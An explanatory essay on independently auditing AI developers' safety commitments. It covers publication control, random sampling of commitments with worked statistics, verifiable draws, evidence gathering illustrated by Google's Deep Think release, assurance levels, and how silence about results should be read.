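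Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni wrote that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Wang wrote that the company's stated reason for dismissing her was her access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it. All three thought the stated reasons were pretexts and warned that their colleagues would become afraid to raise concerns or work with outsiders.

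OpenAI rejects this account. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes a statement from the company's research leaders, who wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They also described a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had mentioned in their open letter. OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluation group. The company says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and it agreed with the letter's recommendations, including bringing in outside assessors.

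OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation and says it generally keeps employment matters private, so outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were justified. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but he accepts that a company may have good reasons it cannot share. Even if OpenAI was right, employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to tell an auditor very little.

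In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Every audit contract should contain such rules, and staff should receive them before the first interview. The rules should specify what employees may discuss without permission, and the company should promise not to punish anyone for truthful answers within those limits. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. The auditor should also be able to choose whom to interview from a full list of people on the relevant teams, and give everyone else a confidential way to get in touch.

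### Who controls publication

A company that can block the release of audit reports can make itself look better than the full set would show. If it commissions five audits and releases only the two most favourable, it will give readers a misleading picture even if both are accurate.

Outside evaluators have often worked on terms that give the developer some control over what is published. METR (2026) disclosed that it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model under a confidentiality agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post about the evaluation. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI wrote that it reported outside testers' findings in its own documents about each model "where possible and relevant", which left the company to decide what was relevant.

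Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. This is a real difficulty, since an evaluator may be unable to explain a risk without details of how the company trains its model. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open.

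Anthropic is developing three levels of access. Evaluators at the first level carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is at this level and is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report. Evaluators at the second level receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may dispute in public. METR is at the third level and has similar publication rights and much deeper access.

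Apollo has comparable protection at OpenAI. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo is allowed to explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Transluce has weaker rights. Mowshowitz notes that it can't share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Such findings may be important, because companies use their newest systems internally before anyone outside can test them.

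Companies also want time to respond before publication. One of OpenAI's principles for assessors gives the company time to fix problems first, which makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. Brundage and colleagues think companies should also have a chance to correct factual errors, as long as they cannot influence the conclusions. The contract should set a deadline for both fixes and corrections, after which the auditor may publish. Without one, a company could block publication by delaying its response. A company that repairs a breach before the deadline deserves credit for the repair, but the verdict for the audited period should not change.

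Homewood and colleagues would accept less publicity. In their minimal approach, the company only acknowledges that a review took place. In their middle approach, it publishes the overall result and gives a summary report privately to important stakeholders. Confidential reviews can still help a board find problems, and managers may be more open with a reviewer who won't publish. But a company that announces a review without its result may get credit for the review even if it failed.

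One inexpensive safeguard is to announce every audit before it starts, with its scope, its expected publication date and the contract terms that limit it. Readers will then know if a report is missing. A company would find it harder to release only its two best audits if the public knew there had been five.

### When to turn the work down

Sometimes the company will not agree to acceptable terms, a problem for which professional accountants already have rules. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, an international standard for checks on information other than past financial accounts, requires an auditor to establish that an engagement has a rational purpose before accepting it. The auditor considers, among other things, whether the engagement leaves out part of the information, and why. The auditor must also generally refuse if the company's restrictions would make it impossible to reach a conclusion. *ISSA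 5000*, a newer standard for sustainability reports, also requires a rational purpose.

These standards do not bind AI evaluators who don't claim to follow them, but the same questions apply. Larkmoor's managers recommended auditing four of its ten pledges, so an auditor would first have to ask why they left out the other six. The narrow scope would have a rational purpose if a customer needed to know only about those four subjects. But if the managers chose them because they expected better results, the scope would lack a rational purpose, and the auditor should insist on covering all ten pledges or decline the work.

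If an evaluator refuses restrictive terms, the company may hire someone less careful or cancel the audit. An evaluator can often do useful work under such terms, as METR did when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol and disclosed that OpenAI had to approve its post. The evaluator can accept this kind of work as a test of particular models or claims, and require in the contract that the company never describe it as an audit of its commitments.

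## Choosing which commitments to check

An auditor who can choose freely from a fixed list of commitments still has to decide how many to check. If there isn't time to check them all, the auditor also needs a way to choose that doesn't favour either kept or broken commitments.

### Whether to sample at all

Many lists of commitments are short enough to check in full, as Wang and colleagues did with the White House commitments. A complete check avoids both selection bias and complaints about what the auditor left out. The G7 Research Group has a much better reason to sample than most auditors of AI companies do, because its lists contain well over a hundred commitments.

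Wang and colleagues used only public documents, though, and checking internal evidence takes much longer. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a limited audit of one AI system would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a deeper one lasting several months $1 million or more. They expect even the deeper audit to rely on samples, and they warn that it cannot detect problems in systems or processes outside those samples.

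The choice is therefore often between breadth and depth. Suppose a company has made 40 commitments and the auditor has 80 working days. The auditor could spend two days on each commitment, or five days on each of 16. Two days might be enough only to read a policy and request one record, so the auditor could label many commitments "not determinable". If 16 were labelled this way, the compliance rate could lie anywhere in a range of 40 percentage points, because the company may have kept all 16 or none. A thorough check of 16 commitments drawn at random would give a range of about the same width (19 points either way, with 95 per cent confidence, if the company kept 24 of the 40). The quick check of all 40 would therefore be no more precise, and its verdicts would be based on less evidence.

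An auditor can also combine quick and thorough checks. A one-day check of each of the 40 commitments leaves 40 days, enough for eight thorough checks. Suppose the quick checks suggest that the company kept 30 commitments and broke ten. The auditor then picks five of the 30 and three of the ten at random and checks them thoroughly. If the company kept four of the five and broke all three of the others, the best estimate is that it kept four-fifths of the 30 and none of the ten. That is 24 of 40, or 60 per cent, compared with 75 per cent from the quick checks. Eight thorough checks are too few for a precise correction, but they give some idea of how reliable the quick checks are.

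### Ways of drawing at random

In a simple random sample, every commitment has the same chance of selection. If the auditor draws ten of 40, each has a 25 per cent chance, and the share of the ten that the company kept is an unbiased estimate of the compliance rate. For a company that kept 24 of its 40 commitments, the typical error is about 14 percentage points. The method is easy to explain and requires no judgement about which commitments matter. But chance can produce a lopsided sample, such as one in which nine of the ten commitments are promises to publish something.

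Drawing separately within groups, which statisticians call stratified sampling, prevents this. Suppose 20 of the 40 commitments are promises to publish documents and the other 20 concern the company's internal work, and the company kept 18 of the first group and six of the second. If the auditor draws five from each group, the typical error falls from 14 points to 11, about what a simple random sample of 14 would achieve. The error falls because the company kept far more of the commitments in one group than in the other. If it had kept 12 in each, grouping would have made almost no difference to the error.

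Homewood and colleagues describe a version of this for reviews based on a list of controls. They group the controls by objective, and the reviewer tests a random set from each group, so no objective is left out by chance. In their hypothetical example, the objective is to keep the company's safety case (its structured argument that a model is safe) accurate after release, and the five controls for it include a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release.

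An auditor may also want to check some commitments more often than others without ignoring any. This is possible as long as the auditor knows each commitment's chance of selection and corrects for it. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, proposed the standard correction:

estimated number kept = Σ (yᵢ / πᵢ), summed over the commitments checked

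Here yᵢ is 1 if the company kept commitment i and 0 if it broke it, and πᵢ is the probability that the draw includes commitment i. Dividing the result by the number of commitments on the list gives the estimated compliance rate.

Dividing by πᵢ gives each commitment a weight. A commitment with a one-in-four chance of being drawn has a weight of four, so it represents itself and three others that the auditor did not draw. The estimate is right on average because a kept commitment adds 1/πᵢ to the total with probability πᵢ, which averages to one. Penn State's *Unequal Probability Sampling* explains that the method works whether or not the same item can be drawn twice. If every commitment has the same chance, the result is the average of the sample, as *Unequal probability sampling* shows.

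Weighting can't correct the estimate if a manager picked the commitments, because nobody knows the probabilities of selection. It also fails if some commitments had no chance of selection, since no weight can account for them. Very small probabilities are risky too. A commitment with a one-in-ten chance of selection has a weight of ten, so on a list of 40, one wrong verdict would shift the estimated compliance rate by 25 percentage points. Auditors should also fix the number of commitments they draw from each group. If they decide on each commitment by a separate random choice, the weights can add up to more than the number of commitments on the list, and the estimated compliance rate can exceed 100 per cent.

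An auditor can rotate the checks over several years. For example, checking 32 less serious commitments at eight a year would take four years. If the auditor instead drew eight at random from all 32 each year, each commitment would have a 32 per cent chance of going unchecked in all four audits. Strict rotation ensures that every commitment is checked, but it makes the checks predictable. After three years the company knows which eight are left, and it knows that the ones just checked won't be checked again soon.

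A compromise is to draw six of the eight from commitments the auditor has not yet checked, and two from those already checked. Starting with eight new ones in the first year, this would cover all 32 within five years, and the auditor could still check any commitment again. The estimate for a single year would still depend on only eight verdicts, and pooling several years would mix the company's recent conduct with older conduct.

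Rotation works better for promises about things that change slowly. Brundage and colleagues suggest assessing such things, including governance and safety culture, once or twice a year, and reviewing training runs and releases as they happen. An auditor could check every few years whether the board reviews the safety framework, but a company could release and retire several models between two checks of its promise to test them.

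### Why severity should count

A simple random sample of commitments is as likely to include a deadline for publishing a report as a promise not to deploy a model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds. If the auditor draws ten of 40 commitments, each has a 75 per cent chance of being left out. Most readers would rather know whether the company kept its promise about deployment than have a precise compliance rate.

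Checking the commitments whose breach would be most harmful also lets auditors spend their time where a discovery could do the most good. If a company has stopped testing its models for help with biological weapons, finding out could lead it to resume before anyone gets hurt. Ranking by severity also helps auditors avoid choosing commitments just because the evidence is easy to get. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can easily, and often unintentionally, audit what is most legible instead of what matters most for risk.

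Severity alone is a poor basis for choosing which commitments to check. People disagree about which breaches would be worst, and some modest commitments matter because they help people discover breaches of others. A confidential channel for staff concerns looks minor beside a test for biological weapons, but an employee might use the channel to report that the company had skipped the test. If auditors rank commitments only by direct harm, they will leave out the channel every year, and the company will soon notice that no one checks it.

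### Checking the grave commitments and drawing the rest

The best design for most audits is to check every grave commitment and a random sample of the others. The harm labels already on the list show which commitments are grave. Each grave commitment is certain to be selected, so it has a weight of one.

Suppose a company has made 40 commitments and the auditor labels eight of them as grave. The auditor checks all eight, plus eight drawn at random from the other 32.

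| | On the list | Checked | Kept | Weight | Estimated number kept on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grave commitments | 8 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Other commitments | 32 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| **All** | **40** | **16** | **10** | | **28 (70%)** |

Pooling the 16 verdicts would give 10 of 16, or 62.5 per cent. This is too low because grave commitments make up half of those checked but only a fifth of the list, and the company kept them less often than the others. If it had kept them more often than the others, the pooled figure would have been too high.

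The finding that the company broke four of its eight grave commitments involves no sampling at all, and it is probably more important than the 70 per cent. The uncertainty in the overall rate comes entirely from the 24 commitments that the auditor did not check. A rough formula gives the typical error:

(32/40) × √((1 − 8/32) × 0.75 × 0.25 / (8 − 1)) ≈ 0.11

The 0.75 and 0.25 are the shares of the eight drawn commitments that the company kept and broke, respectively. Multiplying the typical error by 1.96 gives a 95 per cent margin of about 22 percentage points either way, which would put the compliance rate between 48 and 92 per cent.

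The top of that range is impossible because the auditor has already found six broken commitments, so the company can have kept at most 34 of the 40, or 85 per cent. The formula uses a normal distribution (a symmetrical bell curve) as an approximation, which works badly for a sample of eight.

A better method is to consider every possible number of kept commitments among the 32 and rule out those that would make the auditor's result very unlikely. If the company kept K of the 32, the probability of drawing exactly x kept ones in a sample of eight is

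C(K, x) × C(32 − K, 8 − x) / C(32, 8)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If the company had kept only 12 of the 32, the auditor would have had a 1.8 per cent chance of drawing six or more kept ones. That is below the usual cut-off of 2.5 per cent at each end, so 12 is ruled out. With 13 the chance is 3.1 per cent, so 13 remains possible. At the other end, if the company had kept 30, the auditor would have had a 5.6 per cent chance of drawing both broken ones, so 30 remains possible too. Adding the four grave commitments that the company kept gives a range of 17 to 34 out of 40, or 42.5 to 85 per cent.

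This is still too wide for the auditor to be confident that the company kept more than half its commitments. More checks would help a lot on such a short list. If the auditor drew 16 of the 32 commitments and found that the company kept 12, the rough margin would shrink from 22 points to 12 points.

The next table compares the combined design with some alternatives, assuming the company kept four of the eight grave commitments and 24 of the other 32.

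| Design | Grave breaches found, on average (of four) | Typical error in the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Check all 40 | 4 | None |
| Draw 16 from the whole list | 1.6 | 9 points |
| Draw 6 of the 8 grave and 10 of the 32 others | 3 | 9 points |
| Check all 8 grave and draw 8 of the 32 others | 4 | 11 points |

With the combined design, the auditor finds every grave breach using the same 16 checks, and the typical error rises by only about two points. This works because the grave group is small. If the auditor had labelled 14 commitments as grave, only two checks would have remained for the other 26. Each would have had a weight of 13, so a single verdict would have moved the estimate by more than 32 points. In that case the auditor should ask for a larger budget or sample the grave commitments too, giving each a high probability of selection.

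Hosts, companies and critics will often want the auditor to check particular commitments. Their suggestions can be valuable, since a former employee may know exactly where a breach is. The auditor should report the results under a separate heading, with the nominator's name or role, and leave them out of the estimate. Suppose the auditor draws eight commitments at random and estimates 70 per cent. Adding three others that the company nominated and had kept would raise the estimate to 75 per cent. Adding three broken commitments nominated by a critic would instead lower it to 54 per cent.

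Nominated commitments should still stay in the pool for the random draw so that the estimate covers the whole list. If one is drawn, its verdict counts in both sets of results. Keeping the two sets separate also allows a comparison that existing checks lack. If nominated commitments do much better than randomly drawn ones over many audits, readers will know roughly how much companies' results improve when they choose what is checked. Three nominations in one audit are far too few to show this.

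### The chance of finding a breach

Sometimes a reader only wants to know whether a company has broken any commitment at all, perhaps because it claims to have kept every one. Random sampling is good at answering this when breaches are common. Suppose a company has broken six of its 30 commitments and the auditor draws ten. The probability that all ten come from the 24 kept ones is

C(24, 10) / C(30, 10) ≈ 0.065

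so the auditor has a 93.5 per cent chance of drawing at least one broken commitment. If the company chooses the ten and avoids those it broke, the chance is zero. It could even submit a completely different ten the following year and pass again.

The chance falls quickly when there are fewer breaches to find:

| Broken commitments among the 30 | Chance that a random ten include at least one |
|---|---|
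| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 3 | 72% |
| 6 | 93.5% |

The auditor would have to check 29 of the 30 commitments to have a 95 per cent chance of catching a single breach. This is another reason to check every grave commitment, since one breach could cause a disaster.

The same calculation shows how much an auditor can conclude from a clean result. If the auditor draws ten of 30 commitments at random and the company kept all ten, the auditor can rule out seven or more breaches with 95 per cent confidence. The company could still have broken six, a fifth of the total. All these figures assume that the auditor recognises a breach when one comes up, which Larkmoor's auditor failed to do with the pledge on biological weapons.

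### When to announce the selection

A random draw loses much of its value if the company learns too early which commitments were drawn. Suppose a company would normally keep 24 of its 40 commitments. In January an auditor draws ten at random and tells the company which they are. The company concentrates on those and keeps nine, but its staff have less time for the other 30, of which it keeps only 15. Announcing the sample has made it unrepresentative, so the auditor reports 90 per cent compliance when the true figure is still 24 of 40, or 60 per cent.

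Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why effort shifts this way. They model an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure some much better than others. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking and drill the basic skills being tested. They also mention a South Carolina teacher who in 1989 gave her classes the answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

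In the main version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the worker's cost depends only on total effort, however the worker divides it. An extra hour then goes to whichever task brings the larger reward, and the worker will pursue rewards on two tasks only if an hour on each earns the same. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete with it for the worker's time, and that sometimes a fixed wage is best.

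Unlike a worker, a company can hire more people if its safety staff are overstretched. But if managers care about audit results and staff time is short, promises that an auditor is sure to check will draw effort away from those nobody will check. Giving similar promises an equal chance of selection removes the reason to favour one over another. In the model, it can also help to give easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A company whose security engineers don't also write its public reports has less opportunity to shift effort from security to reporting.

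Secrecy has drawbacks too. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares exams with speed traps and asks whether drivers should know where the police are. Drivers who know slow down there and speed everywhere else, while those who don't must weigh the chance of a fine on every road. Secrecy works better when the threat of a fine is strong enough to deter them. When police are few and fines are low, drivers may speed everywhere if the locations are secret, and announcing them at least makes some roads safe. By the same reasoning, Lazear recommends telling students who find learning hard exactly what an exam will cover.

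If an auditor checks ten of 40 equally costly commitments without revealing which ten in advance, each breach has a one-in-four chance of discovery. A company that cared only about costs would keep its commitments if discovery cost it more than four times what it saved by breaking one. If discovery cost less than that, the company would break all 40, whereas announcing the ten in advance could have led it to keep those. Real companies have other reasons to keep their word, but a bad audit result may cause only brief embarrassment. A one-in-four chance of discovery may therefore be too weak a deterrent for the most serious commitments.

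An auditor can combine the two approaches. Before the year begins, the auditor announces that it will check every grave commitment and that each of the others has a one-in-four chance of being checked. It draws the sample only after the year ends. The company then has the strongest reason to keep its grave commitments, and it cannot safely neglect any of the others or shift effort towards the ones that will be drawn.

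Another option is to pick one subject at random each year, such as security, announce it, and check every commitment on it. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, argue that police who want to minimise crime may do best with occasional, random bursts of intense surveillance. Concentrated audits might likewise deter breaches that checks spread thinly across subjects would not. But they would be a poor way to estimate overall compliance, because a company may be much better at security than at reporting incidents, and would have had time to improve on the announced subject.

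The auditor must also decide how much notice to give before a visit. Homewood and colleagues warn of "review-time behavior", in which employees temporarily change their practices around an expected review. They note that this can be useful if reviews coincide with model releases, because staff will then be most careful when the risk is greatest. Brundage and colleagues want regular unannounced inspections for their most demanding level of audit, although they consider audits at that level infeasible today. If the auditor draws the sample after the year ends, the company can no longer change its conduct during that year, so short notice matters mainly because it leaves less time to tidy up records.

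### A draw that anyone can verify

Readers also need to be able to confirm that the draw was random. An auditor who secretly made two draws and used the more favourable one would inflate the company's result. If the company had kept 24 of 40 commitments and the auditor drew ten each time, the better draw would show about 68 per cent compliance on average instead of 60.

A public procedure can rule this out:

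1. After freezing the list, the auditor publishes it with a number for each commitment. The same document gives the groups, how many commitments the auditor will draw from each, and the exact rule for turning a random number into a selection.
2. The auditor names a future source of random numbers that neither side controls, such as a particular national lottery draw.
3. After the lottery, the auditor adds the winning numbers to the number of each commitment and runs the result through SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into a long, unpredictable number. The auditor sorts each group by these outputs and takes as many from the top as planned.
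4. The auditor publishes the selection, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

Publishing the rules first is a form of pre-registration, which Brundage and colleagues recommend for evaluations in general. Scientists use it to show that they did not adjust their methods after seeing the results. Naming a single lottery draw in advance also matters, because an auditor who chose among several afterwards would in effect be drawing again.

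A disadvantage of this procedure is that the company learns the selection when the auditor does. An auditor who wants to request records before the company knows which commitments they concern can add a secret number to the calculation. Before the lottery, the auditor generates a long random number and publishes only its SHA-256 output as a fingerprint. The selection then depends on both the lottery and the secret number, so the company cannot work out the selection. When the auditor reveals the number in the final report, readers can check that it matches the fingerprint and repeat the draw. The auditor could not have chosen the number to suit the lottery result, because the fingerprint was already public.

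If the company and the auditor prefer not to use software, they can draw numbered slips from a box in front of an independent witness. Whichever method they use, the auditor should not redraw because a selected commitment is awkward or slow to check. If commitments are added to the list's addendum after the draw, the auditor makes a separate draw that gives them the same chance of selection as similar commitments on the original list.

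## Gathering evidence that the developer did not select

A random draw determines which commitments an auditor checks, but the company still holds most of the evidence. It can offer the models it tested most thoroughly, the most flattering documents, records from a good month, or the employees least likely to complain. Larkmoor supplied test reports for three of its five models, and its auditor concluded that the company had kept the pledge.

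Public evidence can mislead in the same way. Gallagher reports an example in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, the advocacy group that tracks the Seoul commitments. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that rules out deploying a model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent, just under the threshold, and an auditor who looked only at that model would have found nothing wrong.

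Which pages an auditor reads can matter as much as which models the auditor examines. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex that it was activating the safeguards for a "High" cybersecurity rating. On page 29, according to Gallagher, it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet its framework's standard. OpenAI argues that the framework was ambiguous and that the disputed safeguards were meant only for models that can also act on their own for long periods. Two outside critics thought the wording was clear. An auditor who read only the introduction would not have known about this dispute.

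### Checking one promise, release by release

To check a promise to test new models for severe risks before release, the auditor starts with a list of everything the company released in the period. Compiling this list is harder than it may seem. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers maintain portfolios of systems, including previews for partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. They call it "portfolio blindness" when an audit establishes that the flagship is safe but misses a riskier system elsewhere.

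The company can supply a first list of its model releases. The auditor then compares it with product announcements, developer documentation, the menus of the company's apps and the catalogues of cloud services that sell its models. Each entry needs the exact model version, any special modes, the date the first outsider got access, and the tests the company relied on. The auditor must also decide in advance whether a preview for a few trusted testers counts as a release.

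If a company has made only five releases, the auditor should check them all. If it has made 24 and skipped the tests for three, a random sample of eight has a 72 per cent chance of including at least one of those three. If the company tested all eight releases in the sample, the auditor can rule out with 95 per cent confidence that seven or more of the 24 went untested, but cannot rule out six. It therefore makes sense to always check the most capable models and sample the rest at random, as with grave commitments.

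For each release drawn, the auditor asks for:

- the original test logs, with dates and the version of the model tested;
- the results of every run, so that the company can't submit the best of five;
- the record of the decision to release, including who approved it and what they had seen;
- the log of the system that put the model in front of users.

A finished report is a poor substitute for records such as deployment logs. Suppose a company completes its report on 3 March and releases the model on 9 March, so the order appears correct. The deployment log shows that on 7 March engineers replaced the tested version with one they had trained further. The report is genuine, but it describes a version that the public never used.

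The second source should be one that the testing team could not easily have altered. Records of computing use will show whether a large test ran on the day in question, and outside testers will have their own emails about when they got access. The auditor can also rerun one of the tests. Two documents from the same team don't corroborate each other much, since one may repeat the other.

Homewood and colleagues suggest appointing a liaison to save time, and they expect legal staff to oversee some disclosures. Both arrangements are reasonable, but they also mean that someone can filter the evidence before the auditor sees it. Where security allows, the auditor should watch an employee run the search, or select records from a complete index, instead of waiting for a folder compiled by the liaison.

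### Google's updated Deep Think

On 12 February 2026, Google released an upgrade to Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends longer on hard problems. 9to5Google (2026) reported that it scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations of that model applied. In a follow-up, Google added that further safety tests had confirmed the model was "safe to launch".

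Google released a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 19 February (SiliconANGLE, *Google introduces Gemini 3.1 Pro model for advanced reasoning tasks*, 2026). Google's announcement, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, describes it as "the upgraded core intelligence" behind the previous week's Deep Think update. By Google's own account, then, the update depended on the new model, and the spokesperson's first answer was wrong or at least badly incomplete. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* notes that Google corrected its initial statement.

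Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1 per cent without Deep Think, so most of the improvement appears to come from the new model rather than the extra thinking time.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the version of the policy then in force, provides for a further risk assessment when a new version of a model has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". It also allows the company to skip steps where an earlier assessment "is still appropriate". According to Mowshowitz, Google's position was that the framework did not technically require new tests but that the company had run some anyway. That reading is possible, since a model can get better at abstract puzzles without becoming more useful to someone building a weapon. But when a score more than doubles, it is hard to know whether the old assessment is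 still appropriate without rerunning at least some of the tests.

Google did run the tests at some point. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a full evaluation that focused on Deep Think mode and found that the model reached none of the framework's critical capability levels. In cybersecurity, the model reached the alert threshold, a lower warning level, as its predecessor had. Deep Think did considerably worse there than the ordinary mode once the evaluators accounted for computing costs. These results are reassuring about the danger, but they don't show when Google ran the tests, because the card is dated only "February 2026" and gives no test dates.

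Users therefore had a new model for seven days while the published severe-risk evaluation covered its predecessor. Public documents do not show whether Google finished testing the new model before 12 February. Google's statement that the evaluations confirmed the model was "safe to launch" suggests that it did, but dated logs would show whether this is so. Google had left a similar gap the year before, when it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that the safety report was still missing.

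Noam Brown of OpenAI thought the critics were missing the point. He argued that a model's abilities depend on how much computing power it uses on each question, so anyone willing to build a system around existing models could already go well beyond Deep Think. On this view, developers should test each model with a lot of computing power from the start, and a new mode would then change little. Mowshowitz found the argument more interesting when people believed that only the mode had changed. An auditor can accept Brown's point and still need to know which model was running, so the list of releases should include modes as well as models.

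In April 2026 Google changed the rule so that a new version needs a further assessment only if its capabilities have materially increased and Google believes the increase could undermine its case that the risks are acceptable (Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026). The new wording would make Google's position on Deep Think easier to defend, but an auditor has to judge Deep Think's February release by the September 2025 wording.

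### How much of the company's word an audit relies on

How fully an auditor can answer such a question depends on access. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The feasibility estimates date from January 2026.

| Level | Access | Reliance on the company | What it can miss | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
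| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; use of several versions of one system through its programming interface; a few internal documents and interviews | Heavy: the auditor mostly takes formal statements at face value | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems | Achievable, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the inner workings of key systems; samples of training and test logs; decision records; interviews across teams | Moderate: most conclusions rest on direct evidence, but the auditor assumes that samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving them | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment | Expected by mid-2026 |
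| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, relevant staff and safety communications; authority to examine anything | Low: the auditor still assumes that the monitoring works | Very sophisticated deception | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections and several independent teams | Minimal: the design assumes that the company may try to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

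The two later dates are conditional on large investments beginning soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

An AAL-1 audit is too shallow to verify the promise to test before release. The auditor could confirm that a test report exists, and perhaps that its findings are plausible, but would rely on the company for the date and for the claim that it released the same model it tested. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's evaluations and compares statistical signatures of the audited and deployed models. That comparison could have revealed in February that Deep Think was not running on Gemini 3 Pro. Brundage and colleagues also say an AAL-2 audit can detect cherry-picking of favourable evaluation results.

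Rerunning tests matters even when nobody is dishonest. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher notes that Karnofsky doesn't believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements, but a reader who has only the company's summary cannot check whether it did.

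The assessments that METR and Apollo Research began at Anthropic and OpenAI in the autumn have several features of AAL-2, including access to internal records and conversations with staff. Roughly this level of access is therefore possible now, although companies may be less willing to grant it to auditors checking whether they kept their promises. The random draw described earlier also strengthens an AAL-2 audit where it is weakest, because the auditor no longer has to assume that the sampled releases are representative of the list, only that the list is complete.

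### Three rules for missing evidence

Even a good audit will find no evidence either way for some commitments, and the rule for scoring these can affect the score more than anything the auditor finds. Wang and colleagues scored missing public evidence as zero, which they thought was fair because the commitments were prominent and the companies say they support transparency. This rule also leaves each company in control of its own score, since it can always publish more evidence.

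The rule affects a large part of their results. About 225 of the 480 scores are zeros, and only 40 of those concern public reporting, the one commitment that requires companies to publish. Some of the remaining zeros are more doubtful than others. A programme that pays outsiders to report flaws has to be public, so if nobody can find one, it probably doesn't exist. But a programme to detect insider threats can work well in secret, perhaps better than in public, so failing to find one is weaker evidence that it doesn't exist.

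The auditor can instead exclude commitments without evidence from the compliance rate, or mark them "not determinable" and report a range. Suppose two companies each made 20 commitments, kept 12 and broke eight. The first discloses its record on all 20. The second provides proof of nine commitments it kept, one of its breaches becomes public, and the auditor has no evidence on the remaining ten.

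| Rule for missing evidence | Open company | Quiet company |
|---|---|---|
| Count as broken | 60% | 45% |
| Exclude | 60% | 90% |
| Mark not determinable | 60% | 45% to 95% |
| **True compliance rate** | **60%** | **60%** |

Excluding the gaps is the worst of the three methods for an audit, because it rewards companies for hiding their failures. If the open company had concealed all eight breaches, its rate would have risen to 100 per cent. Counting gaps as breaches gives companies a good reason to produce evidence, but here it puts the quiet company's rate 15 points too low and records breaches that nobody has established. The range is the only accurate result for the quiet company, but a company with a lot to hide may prefer a wide range to a low number.

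### When silence is bad news

An auditor can sometimes learn from a developer's choice not to publish a result. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), the economist Paul Milgrom analyses a seller who knows how good a product is and can conceal that information but cannot lie about it. The same reasoning applies to companies deciding whether to publish their safety scores. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and readers assume that a silent company has the average score of 50, every company above 50 will publish. The companies still silent then average 25, so those above 25 publish too. This continues until only the lowest-scoring companies have any reason to stay silent, and readers are right to assume that a silent company scored near 0.

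The argument assumes that readers know the company has a score. Ronald Dye drops this assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), where some managers have nothing to disclose and cannot prove it. Suppose 30 of 120 companies never obtained a score, and the other 90 have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. The 60 that scored above 33 will publish. The 30 that scored lower will stay silent, and readers cannot distinguish them from the 30 that have no score.

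Readers who expect a score of 33 from a silent company are right on average, because half of the silent companies average about 17 and the other half, which are untested, would average 50. A company therefore looks better if it publishes a score of 40 but withholds a score of 20. Silence is still bad news because the average for all companies is 50, although half of the silent companies have no score to withhold.

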